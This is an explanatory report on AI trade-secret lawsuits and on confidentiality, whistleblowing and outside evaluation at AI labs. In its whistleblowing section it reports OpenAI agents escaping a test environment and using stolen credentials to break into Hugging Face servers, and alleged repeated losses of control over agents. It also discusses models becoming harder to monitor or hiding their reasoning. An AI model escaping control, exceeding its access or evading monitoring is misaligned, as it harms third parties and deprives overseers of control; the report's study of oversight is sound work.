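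The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Lin signed on 2 September, temporarily limited Li's work. It required him to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that investigators could find and delete xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed that the files had all been deleted, he could not do any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss the subject with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers.

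For an AI engineer, that came close to a non-compete, which California does not allow. But the order covered files, not what Li remembered. Once xAI confirmed the deletion, he could take a job at a competitor, though he would still have a duty not to disclose xAI's secrets. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court extended it, and Lin later scheduled a hearing on a longer order for 2 December 2025. The case does not appear to have reached trial, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged Li.

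Winning the order made xAI's case against OpenAI harder. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so Li never worked there and could not have used the code as its employee. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of articles by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that stopping an employee quickly protects the secret but also prevents the use that a plaintiff would need to prove against the new employer.

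### Cases with better evidence of use

The evidence was stronger in *Waymo v. Uber*, the best-known earlier case about engineers and AI. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber in February 2017 over lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. Waymo said that Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 of its files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber later bought. A supplier had also accidentally sent Waymo a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own.

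Waymo therefore had evidence both that an engineer had taken its designs and that something similar had turned up at Uber. In May 2017 Judge William Alsup barred Levandowski from working on lidar at Uber, which soon fired him. Waymo first listed 121 alleged secrets but took only eight to trial. The companies settled in February 2018, after four days in court. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Uber did not admit using any secrets, and no jury decided whether it had.

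In *WeRide v. Huang*, WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, accused its former chief executive and a hardware chief of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. The evidence was mostly about how quickly AllRide had progressed. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of the two left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said the allegedly stolen code would only be useful with the radar in that position. In 2019 the court ordered AllRide to stop using the disputed information while the case continued.

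Lin had allowed a similar claim to proceed two months before xAI sued. In that case, the freight company Flexport accused former staff of taking source code to a start-up, Freightmate AI. Flexport alleged that the former staff still had the code, that the start-up was launching products at "incredible" speed, and that one product had functions similar to the stolen code. xAI alleged nothing comparable about OpenAI's models.

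| Case | Evidence against the new employer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Waymo v. Uber* | Similar circuit board; Uber had a report on Levandowski's files | Settlement of about $245 million in shares |
| *WeRide v. Huang* | Very fast development; same unusual radar position | Temporary ban on using the disputed information |
| *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* | Staff allegedly kept code; similar product | Claim allowed to proceed |
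| *xAI v. OpenAI* | Contact with a recruiter; questions about past work | Dismissal; appeal pending |

Disputes between AI suppliers can also concern ordinary business information. In September 2025 Scale AI, which sells training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee, Eugene Ling. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents, including customer strategies, and had pitched Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers while still working for Scale. Mercor said that it had no interest in Scale's secrets and that it had never opened the documents, which Ling had told it were in a personal Google Drive. Ling wrote that he had meant no harm. If Mercor had won the customer soon after Ling arrived, Scale would have had a sign that he used the documents, whereas an AI company cannot watch a rival's training runs for signs that its technical secrets are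 being used.

### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's case against OpenAI concerns consumer hardware, not model training. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees and io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought. According to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, Apple accused them of a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into devices. On 3 August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* quotes Apple as calling this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

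OpenAI says it is not aware of any evidence that Apple's complaint has merit, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). But Apple has already got further than xAI did. On 13 October a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The judge also allowed Apple to question OpenAI employees but did not grant everything it asked for, AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reports.

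OpenAI has also agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have specialists copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). Neither step is an admission, and a company that believes it has no stolen secrets gives up little by promising not to use them.

On 14 October OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. No court has yet decided whether either company's accusations are true.

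Hardware cases are easier to prove in one respect. If OpenAI sells a device, Apple can buy one, take it apart and compare the materials and components with its own. xAI can buy access to ChatGPT, but that doesn't let it see how OpenAI trained the model.

### Why doesn't California presume that secrets will leak?

California's courts reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which would let them keep an engineer out of a job merely because secrets would probably leak. But the doctrine's supporters have a reasonable argument. Engineers cannot forget what they know, and others may not notice when they use it, so keeping them out of the job may be the only effective remedy.

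The leading California case is *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), about a sales executive who left one lock manufacturer for another. The appeals court held that the inevitable disclosure doctrine would in effect turn his employment agreement into a non-compete after the fact. California's ban on non-competes would mean little if a judge could impose the same restriction on someone who had never agreed to it.

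Federal judges in California have followed this reasoning even when an employee took something. OpenAI's motion cites a 2025 ruling in *Valeo v. Nvidia*, a dispute that began when an engineer who had moved from Valeo to Nvidia accidentally showed Valeo's source code on a video call. The judge refused to infer that the engineer would inevitably disclose Valeo's secrets. In another cited case, a judge struck out the claim that former employees would inevitably use their old company's secrets at a new company working on the same technology.

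The inevitable disclosure doctrine would apply to almost everyone in AI. An engineer who trained models at one company and takes the same job at a rival will draw on that experience every day. A court that treated this as inevitable disclosure would have to bar most experienced researchers from most of the jobs they are good at. California's rule avoids this, but it leaves AI companies with little protection for secrets that staff remember.

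In another California case, *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), Intel had run software that a supplier allegedly built with Silvaco's stolen source code, but Intel had never had the code itself. The court held that running the software was not using the secret, just as eating a pie is not using its recipe. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a model with a stolen method is using the secret, but someone who only chats with the model is not.

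### How could a company prove that a rival used its method?

Suppose an engineer takes an unpublished training method to a competitor, and the competitor releases a better model a few months later. The old employer would have to show that the method contributed to the model and that the competitor did not discover it independently.

Beck Reed Riden argues that AI makes this especially hard, because even the developers of large models cannot fully explain how they work. I think the argument overstates how much this matters. Nobody can read a training recipe from a model's billions of weights, but the recipe is also in the training code, which people can read. Once a court allows discovery, experts need to find out what the company ran, which they can do without understanding how the network works.

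The harder task for plaintiffs is to reach discovery using only what outsiders can see. Courts have accepted shared mistakes as a sign of copying. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, the judge let the case continue after Autodesk alleged that a rival's design software had the same oddities and bugs as its own. New patents on closely related technology have also helped plaintiffs, but AI companies seldom patent training methods.

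A rapid improvement is weaker evidence in AI than it was in *WeRide*, because every leading company's models improve quickly. Its value depends on how likely an innocent rival was to make the same improvement in that time. If *p* is that probability, and a rival that copied the method was certain to make the improvement, then

odds of copying afterwards = odds of copying beforehand × 1/*p*

A shared mistake can be better evidence of copying than a shared successful method. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance, before anyone examined a rival's model, that the rival had copied a given method. If half of a company's secret methods become known elsewhere every six months, an innocent rival has about a 23% chance of finding that method within ten weeks. Seeing the method in the rival's model after ten weeks raises the probability of copying to about 32%, which is too low to win a civil case,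 where a plaintiff must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If the model also shows an odd mistake that only one independent team in fifty would make, the probability rises to about 96%.

Stolen data is easier to trace than a stolen method. A company can plant a long random string of characters in its private training data and then prompt a rival's model with the start of the string. If the model completes it correctly, it was almost certainly trained on the data. A failure doesn't rule this out, because a model may not memorise a string it was trained on.

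| What the engineer took | What outsiders might notice | What discovery might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Shared bugs | Matching lines, comments or file names |
| Private training data | A model that completes a planted string | Copies of the data |
| A training method | A sudden gain in ability or fall in price | Who first proposed the method, and when |
| Knowledge of a failed experiment | Nothing | Perhaps a message advising against it |
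| General skill | Good work | Nothing the law would treat as theft |

AI companies have good records for such an inquiry because their software stores who changed each line of code and when, along with the settings and results of each experiment. If a competitor first tested a method the week after the engineer arrived and used exactly the same unusual settings, that would be strong evidence, particularly if the engineer had proposed it. If the competitor had records of the same test from six months earlier, they would be a strong defence. Experts could also train two small models, one with the method and one without, to estimate how much computing power it saves. This would help a court set damages but would not show where the competitor got the method.

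Discovery risks exposing other secrets, because the records that could settle the case are full of them. In January 2026 Lin suggested using the controls that courts apply in patent cases, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026). Under the San Francisco court's model order for such cases, outside lawyers and approved experts can read source code on a secure computer without internet access, but the rival's own engineers cannot see it.

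A 2026 appeals ruling may make trade-secret claims even harder to prove. Comet, which makes equipment for chip factories, had won $40 million from its competitor XP Power. In July the Ninth Circuit overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial because the jury had been told that XP Power had to prove it could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* describes the decision as binding precedent. If the burden falls on the owner, an AI company suing over a method would have to show that a competent rival could not readily have worked it out. That could be difficult because leading AI companies often discover similar methods within months of each other.

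### Why failed experiments are so hard to trace

Knowledge of what failed can, in principle, be a trade secret. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade-secret laws, gives the example of lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the results of a failed training run that cost $20 million.

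If a rival avoids repeating that run, it saves the money but leaves almost nothing for an investigator to find, because there is no copied code and no improvement that users would notice. The old employer would have to prove that the rival would otherwise have tried the experiment and that it held back because of the recruit. The rival could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it had read a public paper, run a cheap test on a small model, or had no chips to spare.

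The recruit may also avoid the experiment without consciously remembering that it failed elsewhere. At a hearing in *Waymo v. Uber*, Judge Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to have a frontal lobotomy before taking the next job.

AI agents could make some of this easier to trace. If a recruit tells an agent to skip an experiment because it failed at xAI, the instruction may remain in the agent's logs, and a court could order the company to hand them over. But a careful engineer could leave the experiment off the list given to the agent.

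### Which disputes reach court?

Most of these cases began with copied files, because copying leaves evidence that the old employer can show a judge. xAI had records of uploads and Waymo had evidence of downloads, but neither could have produced a record of what its engineers remembered. When xAI shifted its case towards what Li might have said in recruitment discussions, it had less evidence, and it lost.

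The lawsuits are poor evidence of how much know-how moves between companies. Suppose 100 engineers leave for competitors in a year and all of them take useful knowledge, but five also copy files and their employers catch three. Only those three are likely to face a strong lawsuit, though the other 97 may have taken far more of value. Someone who studied only the lawsuits might conclude that engineers nearly always transfer secrets by copying files, although only five of the 100 did.

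Companies also have reasons not to sue over thefts they know about. A suit reveals that they failed to protect something, and may let the other side demand their records. They can instead settle privately, or take an employee to arbitration, where the public may never hear of the dispute. Other companies may sue partly for reasons besides theft. OpenAI accuses xAI of using the courts to frighten staff out of leaving, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had already brought several cases against OpenAI. But xAI did have evidence that engineers took its code, so the suit against Li cannot have been only a tactic.

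An increase in lawsuits would therefore be poor evidence that more know-how is leaking. The increase could just as easily come from companies logging more file transfers and so catching more of the engineers who copy files.

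## Does confidentiality stop staff from raising safety concerns?

The confidentiality agreements that stop engineers from taking a training method to a rival can also stop them from warning outsiders that the method is dangerous. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the worry that it made the model harder to monitor. Nobody could explain that worry fully without revealing something about the technique, so an employee who explained it to an outside expert may breach their agreement.

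The best-documented disputes are at OpenAI, which dismissed safety researchers in 2024 and again in 2026 for mishandling confidential information. Both times, researchers said the company was really punishing them for their work on safety or security.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He gave his own account two months later in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

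He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. According to thezvi's summary of the interview in *OpenAI #8*, HR then gave him an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that this was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed a sensitive detail. By his account, when he asked what confidential information was left, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he thought OpenAI had already made public. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than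 warning him again, because of the security memo.

OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Both sides accept that he raised concerns, but they disagree about whether that was why he lost his job. Neither side appears to have published the document he shared, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive it was.

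### The exit agreements

A month later, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised OpenAI, including its safety work, could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

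Sam Altman said he had not known about OpenAI's threat to cancel former employees' vested shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel the shares. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not do so. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

The threat could have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Because the agreement was secret, nobody can count how many former employees had something to say but kept quiet.

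In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, senators asked the company to describe its protections against retaliation and its whistleblower channels, including whom those channels reported to.

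### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four current OpenAI employees, withheld their names. The thirteen argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share what they know. They said ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it concerns illegal acts, and many of AI's dangers are not yet illegal.

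They asked the companies to make four commitments:

- Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
- To let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation that has the right expertise.
- To let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

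The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous channel first if an adequate one exists. Until one exists, they wanted staff to remain free to raise concerns publicly. The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it leaves employees to judge when the other channels have failed.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the hack. METR published its report on 26 August, according to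 a letter from Representative Casar's office.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The table lists the reasons the three later gave for their dismissal.

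| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Keeping models' written reasoning monitorable; technical contact for METR's inquiry | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Testing models' alignment; agreements between companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
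| Jasmine Wang | Co-leading the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting |

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said nobody gave him details of what he had done wrong or put anything in writing.

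On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which according to the OpenAI Foundation governs safety and security practices across the company. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, but that "internal policies were being developed in real time" because the inquiry had no precedent. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

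Wang, by contrast, had asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's inbox once she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

All three denied being the source of The Information's article on Astra. They said the article had undermined their work on an agreement between companies to limit models that people cannot monitor. They also denied telling the media about their dismissals. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

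Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, to keep its models monitorable, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations. They also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with such organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment (NPR, *Fired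 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

### What neither side has published

The two sides agree that Korbak communicated with METR as part of his job, that Balesni shared material outside the company, and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. They disagree about whether these actions broke OpenAI's rules and whether they were the real reason for the dismissals.

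OpenAI hasn't published the results of its investigation, the policies it says were clear, or any examples of the information it says the researchers mishandled. The researchers haven't published Korbak's messages to METR, the approvals Balesni says he had, or Wang's requests to the IT department. Some of this evidence may be confidential, so publishing it could harm OpenAI or put the researchers in breach of their agreements. This makes it very hard for outsiders to judge whether someone shared too much.

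Both accounts of the rules could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a clear written policy for ordinary exchanges with outsiders, without anyone knowing how it applied to an urgent inquiry in which METR was reading internal records. In that case, comparing the messages and their dates would show whether Korbak broke a rule his managers were enforcing or one they had been ignoring.

Two of the three had helped to investigate an embarrassing incident, which looks suspicious. But staff who talk to outsiders every day also have far more chances to break a rule about sharing information, so one would expect some of them to be among the dismissed whether or not OpenAI was retaliating. Wang's case is harder to explain by contact with evaluators. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies called for this in an open letter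 in July, but 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter and the company evidently didn't dismiss most of them.

No settlement, lawsuit by the three or official inquiry into their dismissals appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI has kept its ties with METR, which the three had feared it would cut. In mid-November it named METR as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company.

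### Whom does the law let staff tell?

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect and whom those people may tell. None of the laws in the table gives staff a general right to share a company's secrets with an outside evaluator.

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Does it cover telling an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | No | No |
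| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Mostly no | Only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel |
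| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Workers | The employer, a lawyer, listed regulators; others under strict conditions | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety | Yes, if the employer's procedure allows it; otherwise rarely |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | Current and former staff, contractors | Federal regulators, Congress, managers | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |

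Section 1833(b), part of the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, or they cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from that employee under the Act.

The immunity covers only trade-secret claims. It doesn't stop an employer from firing the person, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access to files. It also may not get a lawsuit dismissed early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee who had given company documents to his lawyer asked a court to dismiss the company's suit. The judge refused because it was not yet clear which documents he had taken or whether he meant to use them to report a crime.

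The statute allows someone to reach an official "directly or indirectly". A researcher who gave METR information to pass on to the government might try to rely on that wording, but it would be a risky test case. Korbak's ordinary work with METR would not fit the wording well, because he was helping with an inquiry that OpenAI had commissioned.

**California's SB 53** came into force in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It bars them from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve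 one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

This partly answers the complaint in the "right to warn" letter, because employees can report a danger even if it is not illegal. The same employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can therefore report their company for ignoring its framework, even if no catastrophe is near.

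California's SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, and it may not cover an engineer who chooses training data and notices something alarming. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees, but only when they report suspected violations of law. It also doesn't protect someone from an employer's action for breaching the confidentiality of a trade secret.

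Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees under SB 53, and Wang may have been too. Their conversations with METR and other outside organisations would not have been protected disclosures. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives might have been protected if he was warning them of a catastrophic risk. He would have to show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. To meet that demanding standard, the company would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

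California's attorney general would have been a safer person to tell. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. In the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the allegations are true, a safety researcher who knew the details of those incidents could have told the state far more than the company did, and SB 53 might have protected that researcher.

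**Europe.** The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with a danger may be a breach. The directive also gives people more freedom to disclose trade secrets than American law does. Such a disclosure is lawful if they follow the directive's procedure and have reasonable grounds to believe it is necessary to reveal a breach.

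Staff may go public if they have reason to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months. The directive doesn't treat a private conversation with an evaluator as either a report to the authorities or a public disclosure. An employee could therefore be better protected when telling a newspaper about an imminent danger than when privately asking METR for advice. These rules mainly help staff in AI companies' European offices, and someone employed in San Francisco would find them hard to use.

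Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law, which protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. If an employer's own procedure authorises workers to take concerns to someone outside the company, the law also, unusually, treats this as telling the employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo described such weaknesses. He sent it to OpenAI's board rather than a government agency, but the bill would protect internal reports too. Staff could not sign away its protections. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce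 it if the present Congress ends in January without passing it.

Another federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects employees of publicly listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November. If the company falsely told investors that it had run a particular test on a model, an employee could report the false statement, even if skipping the test broke no safety law.

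### What do the companies promise?

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the dispute over its exit agreements, and has since revised the policy. It bans retaliation against staff who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. It also confirms that they may go to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Since April 2024 staff have also been able to report anonymously through a 24-hour hotline. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and may share some of them with the board's audit committee.

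When OpenAI (2026) announced the revised policy, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. Nine months before the dismissals, OpenAI had therefore publicly told staff that they could report dangers to the government. But the announcement did not mention outside evaluators, so OpenAI had not publicly told staff how much they could tell METR.

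In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Reports about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It made that promise after admitting that some earlier severance agreements had contained such terms.

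Google's and Meta's general codes of conduct forbid retaliation, but they cover every kind of misconduct and barely address dangers that don't involve breaking a rule. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

xAI stated in its 2025 risk framework that staff could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. A former engineer, Devin Kim, has accused it of punishing people who raised concerns inside the company. Kim was one of xAI's first employees and led work on research tools for Grok, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. He says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, before a presentation he was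 due to give its leaders on the subject. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported his lawsuit in June. These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Kim's case doesn't depend on whether he revealed a secret to outsiders, so it may test protection for internal complaints more directly than the OpenAI dispute could.

### Are staff afraid to speak?

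Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had made former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang said the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next. The three knew many of the staff they described, but they were also defending themselves, and they did not name anyone who had kept quiet. No published survey appears to have compared how willing OpenAI's staff were to raise concerns before and after October.

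The public evidence is ambiguous. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed their names to the letter on slowing down AI development. But in November, people familiar with OpenAI spoke anonymously when they told reporters about weaknesses in its security. They may have been afraid to be named, or that may just be how employees usually talk to the press.

Research on other industries suggests that fear of retaliation would be reasonable. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The figure is based on the employees' own claims, and it doesn't show how many others stayed silent.

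Even a moderate chilling effect could matter if few people know about a danger. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If fear halves each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 64%. If the information is restricted to five people, the same change lowers the overall chance from 41% to 23%.

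Compartments that prevent leaks can also prevent staff from warning about safety problems. Giving one safety researcher access to each compartment, with a duty to report problems, would help more than encouraging other staff to be braver about raising concerns.

### Can each employee decide what to share?

AI companies have a serious argument for not letting each employee decide alone whether to share confidential information. Suppose 100 researchers know a secret that would do harm if it got out, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it ought to be shared. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one shares it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The decision falls to whoever is most in favour of sharing, however careful the others are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

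Researchers who mean well can still reveal secrets by accident. A researcher might remove a technique's name from a document but leave in a test result that would let an expert identify the technique. Korbak and Balesni may have been careful and still revealed more than they realised. Employers also can't easily tell a researcher who shares secrets for safety's sake from one who uses safety as an excuse.

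Staff can also give some warnings without revealing secrets. The July letter called for slower development without describing anyone's training methods. But a general warning is easy to dismiss because outsiders can't check it. To show that a particular model is becoming harder to monitor, a researcher needs test results and perhaps an explanation of what changed in the design.

The unilateralist's curse is a much stronger argument against publishing a secret than against showing it to one evaluator who has promised to keep it confidential. The evaluator might still leak it, but can also tell a researcher when a concern is unfounded. If the company alone decides what counts as secret, the executives who want to release a model can also keep the evidence against releasing it confidential. They have their own reasons to misjudge the danger, including the value of their shares.

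OpenAI and the people it dismissed seem to agree that clear rules for working with outside safety organisations would partly solve the problem. The dismissed people recommended such rules, and OpenAI said it accepted their recommendations. The rules could name the evaluators staff may consult, list the subjects that need approval, and set a deadline for giving it. Someone other than the project's manager should decide disputed cases. In Britain, if a company named an evaluator in its procedure for raising concerns, existing whistleblower law would also cover staff's conversations with that evaluator.

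## Can outsiders check a company that keeps its methods secret?

If a company's procedures named approved evaluators, staff would know whom they may consult. But evaluators need to see enough of the company's work to judge whether its models are safe, which can include the designs and training methods it most wants to hide. Some researchers therefore see secrecy as a threat to oversight, while others see it as a safety measure because it keeps powerful methods away from developers who would use them carelessly.

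### What evaluators can't ask

In February 2026 METR began a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers.

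In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, one of the people who ran the assessment described how secrecy limited it. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk of models misbehaving. METR could ask whether a model's design let it reason in something other than English, but couldn't ask a company for a detailed description of its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR saw them. A friend of the assessor compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

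The companies could also redact what they had told METR, so for months only a small group there could see and discuss all of it. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised points the group had missed. This is good evidence that confidentiality makes an evaluation slower and narrower, though the author doesn't say whether any conclusion changed. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

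Secrecy can also stop safety lessons from spreading. If a company discovers that a new training method makes its models deceptive, it may be unable to warn its rivals without describing the method. Some lessons do become public. Planned Obsolescence notes that several companies have reported accidentally training models on their own chains of thought, which risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning. But nobody can say what share of these lessons stays secret, because the ones companies keep to themselves leave no public record.

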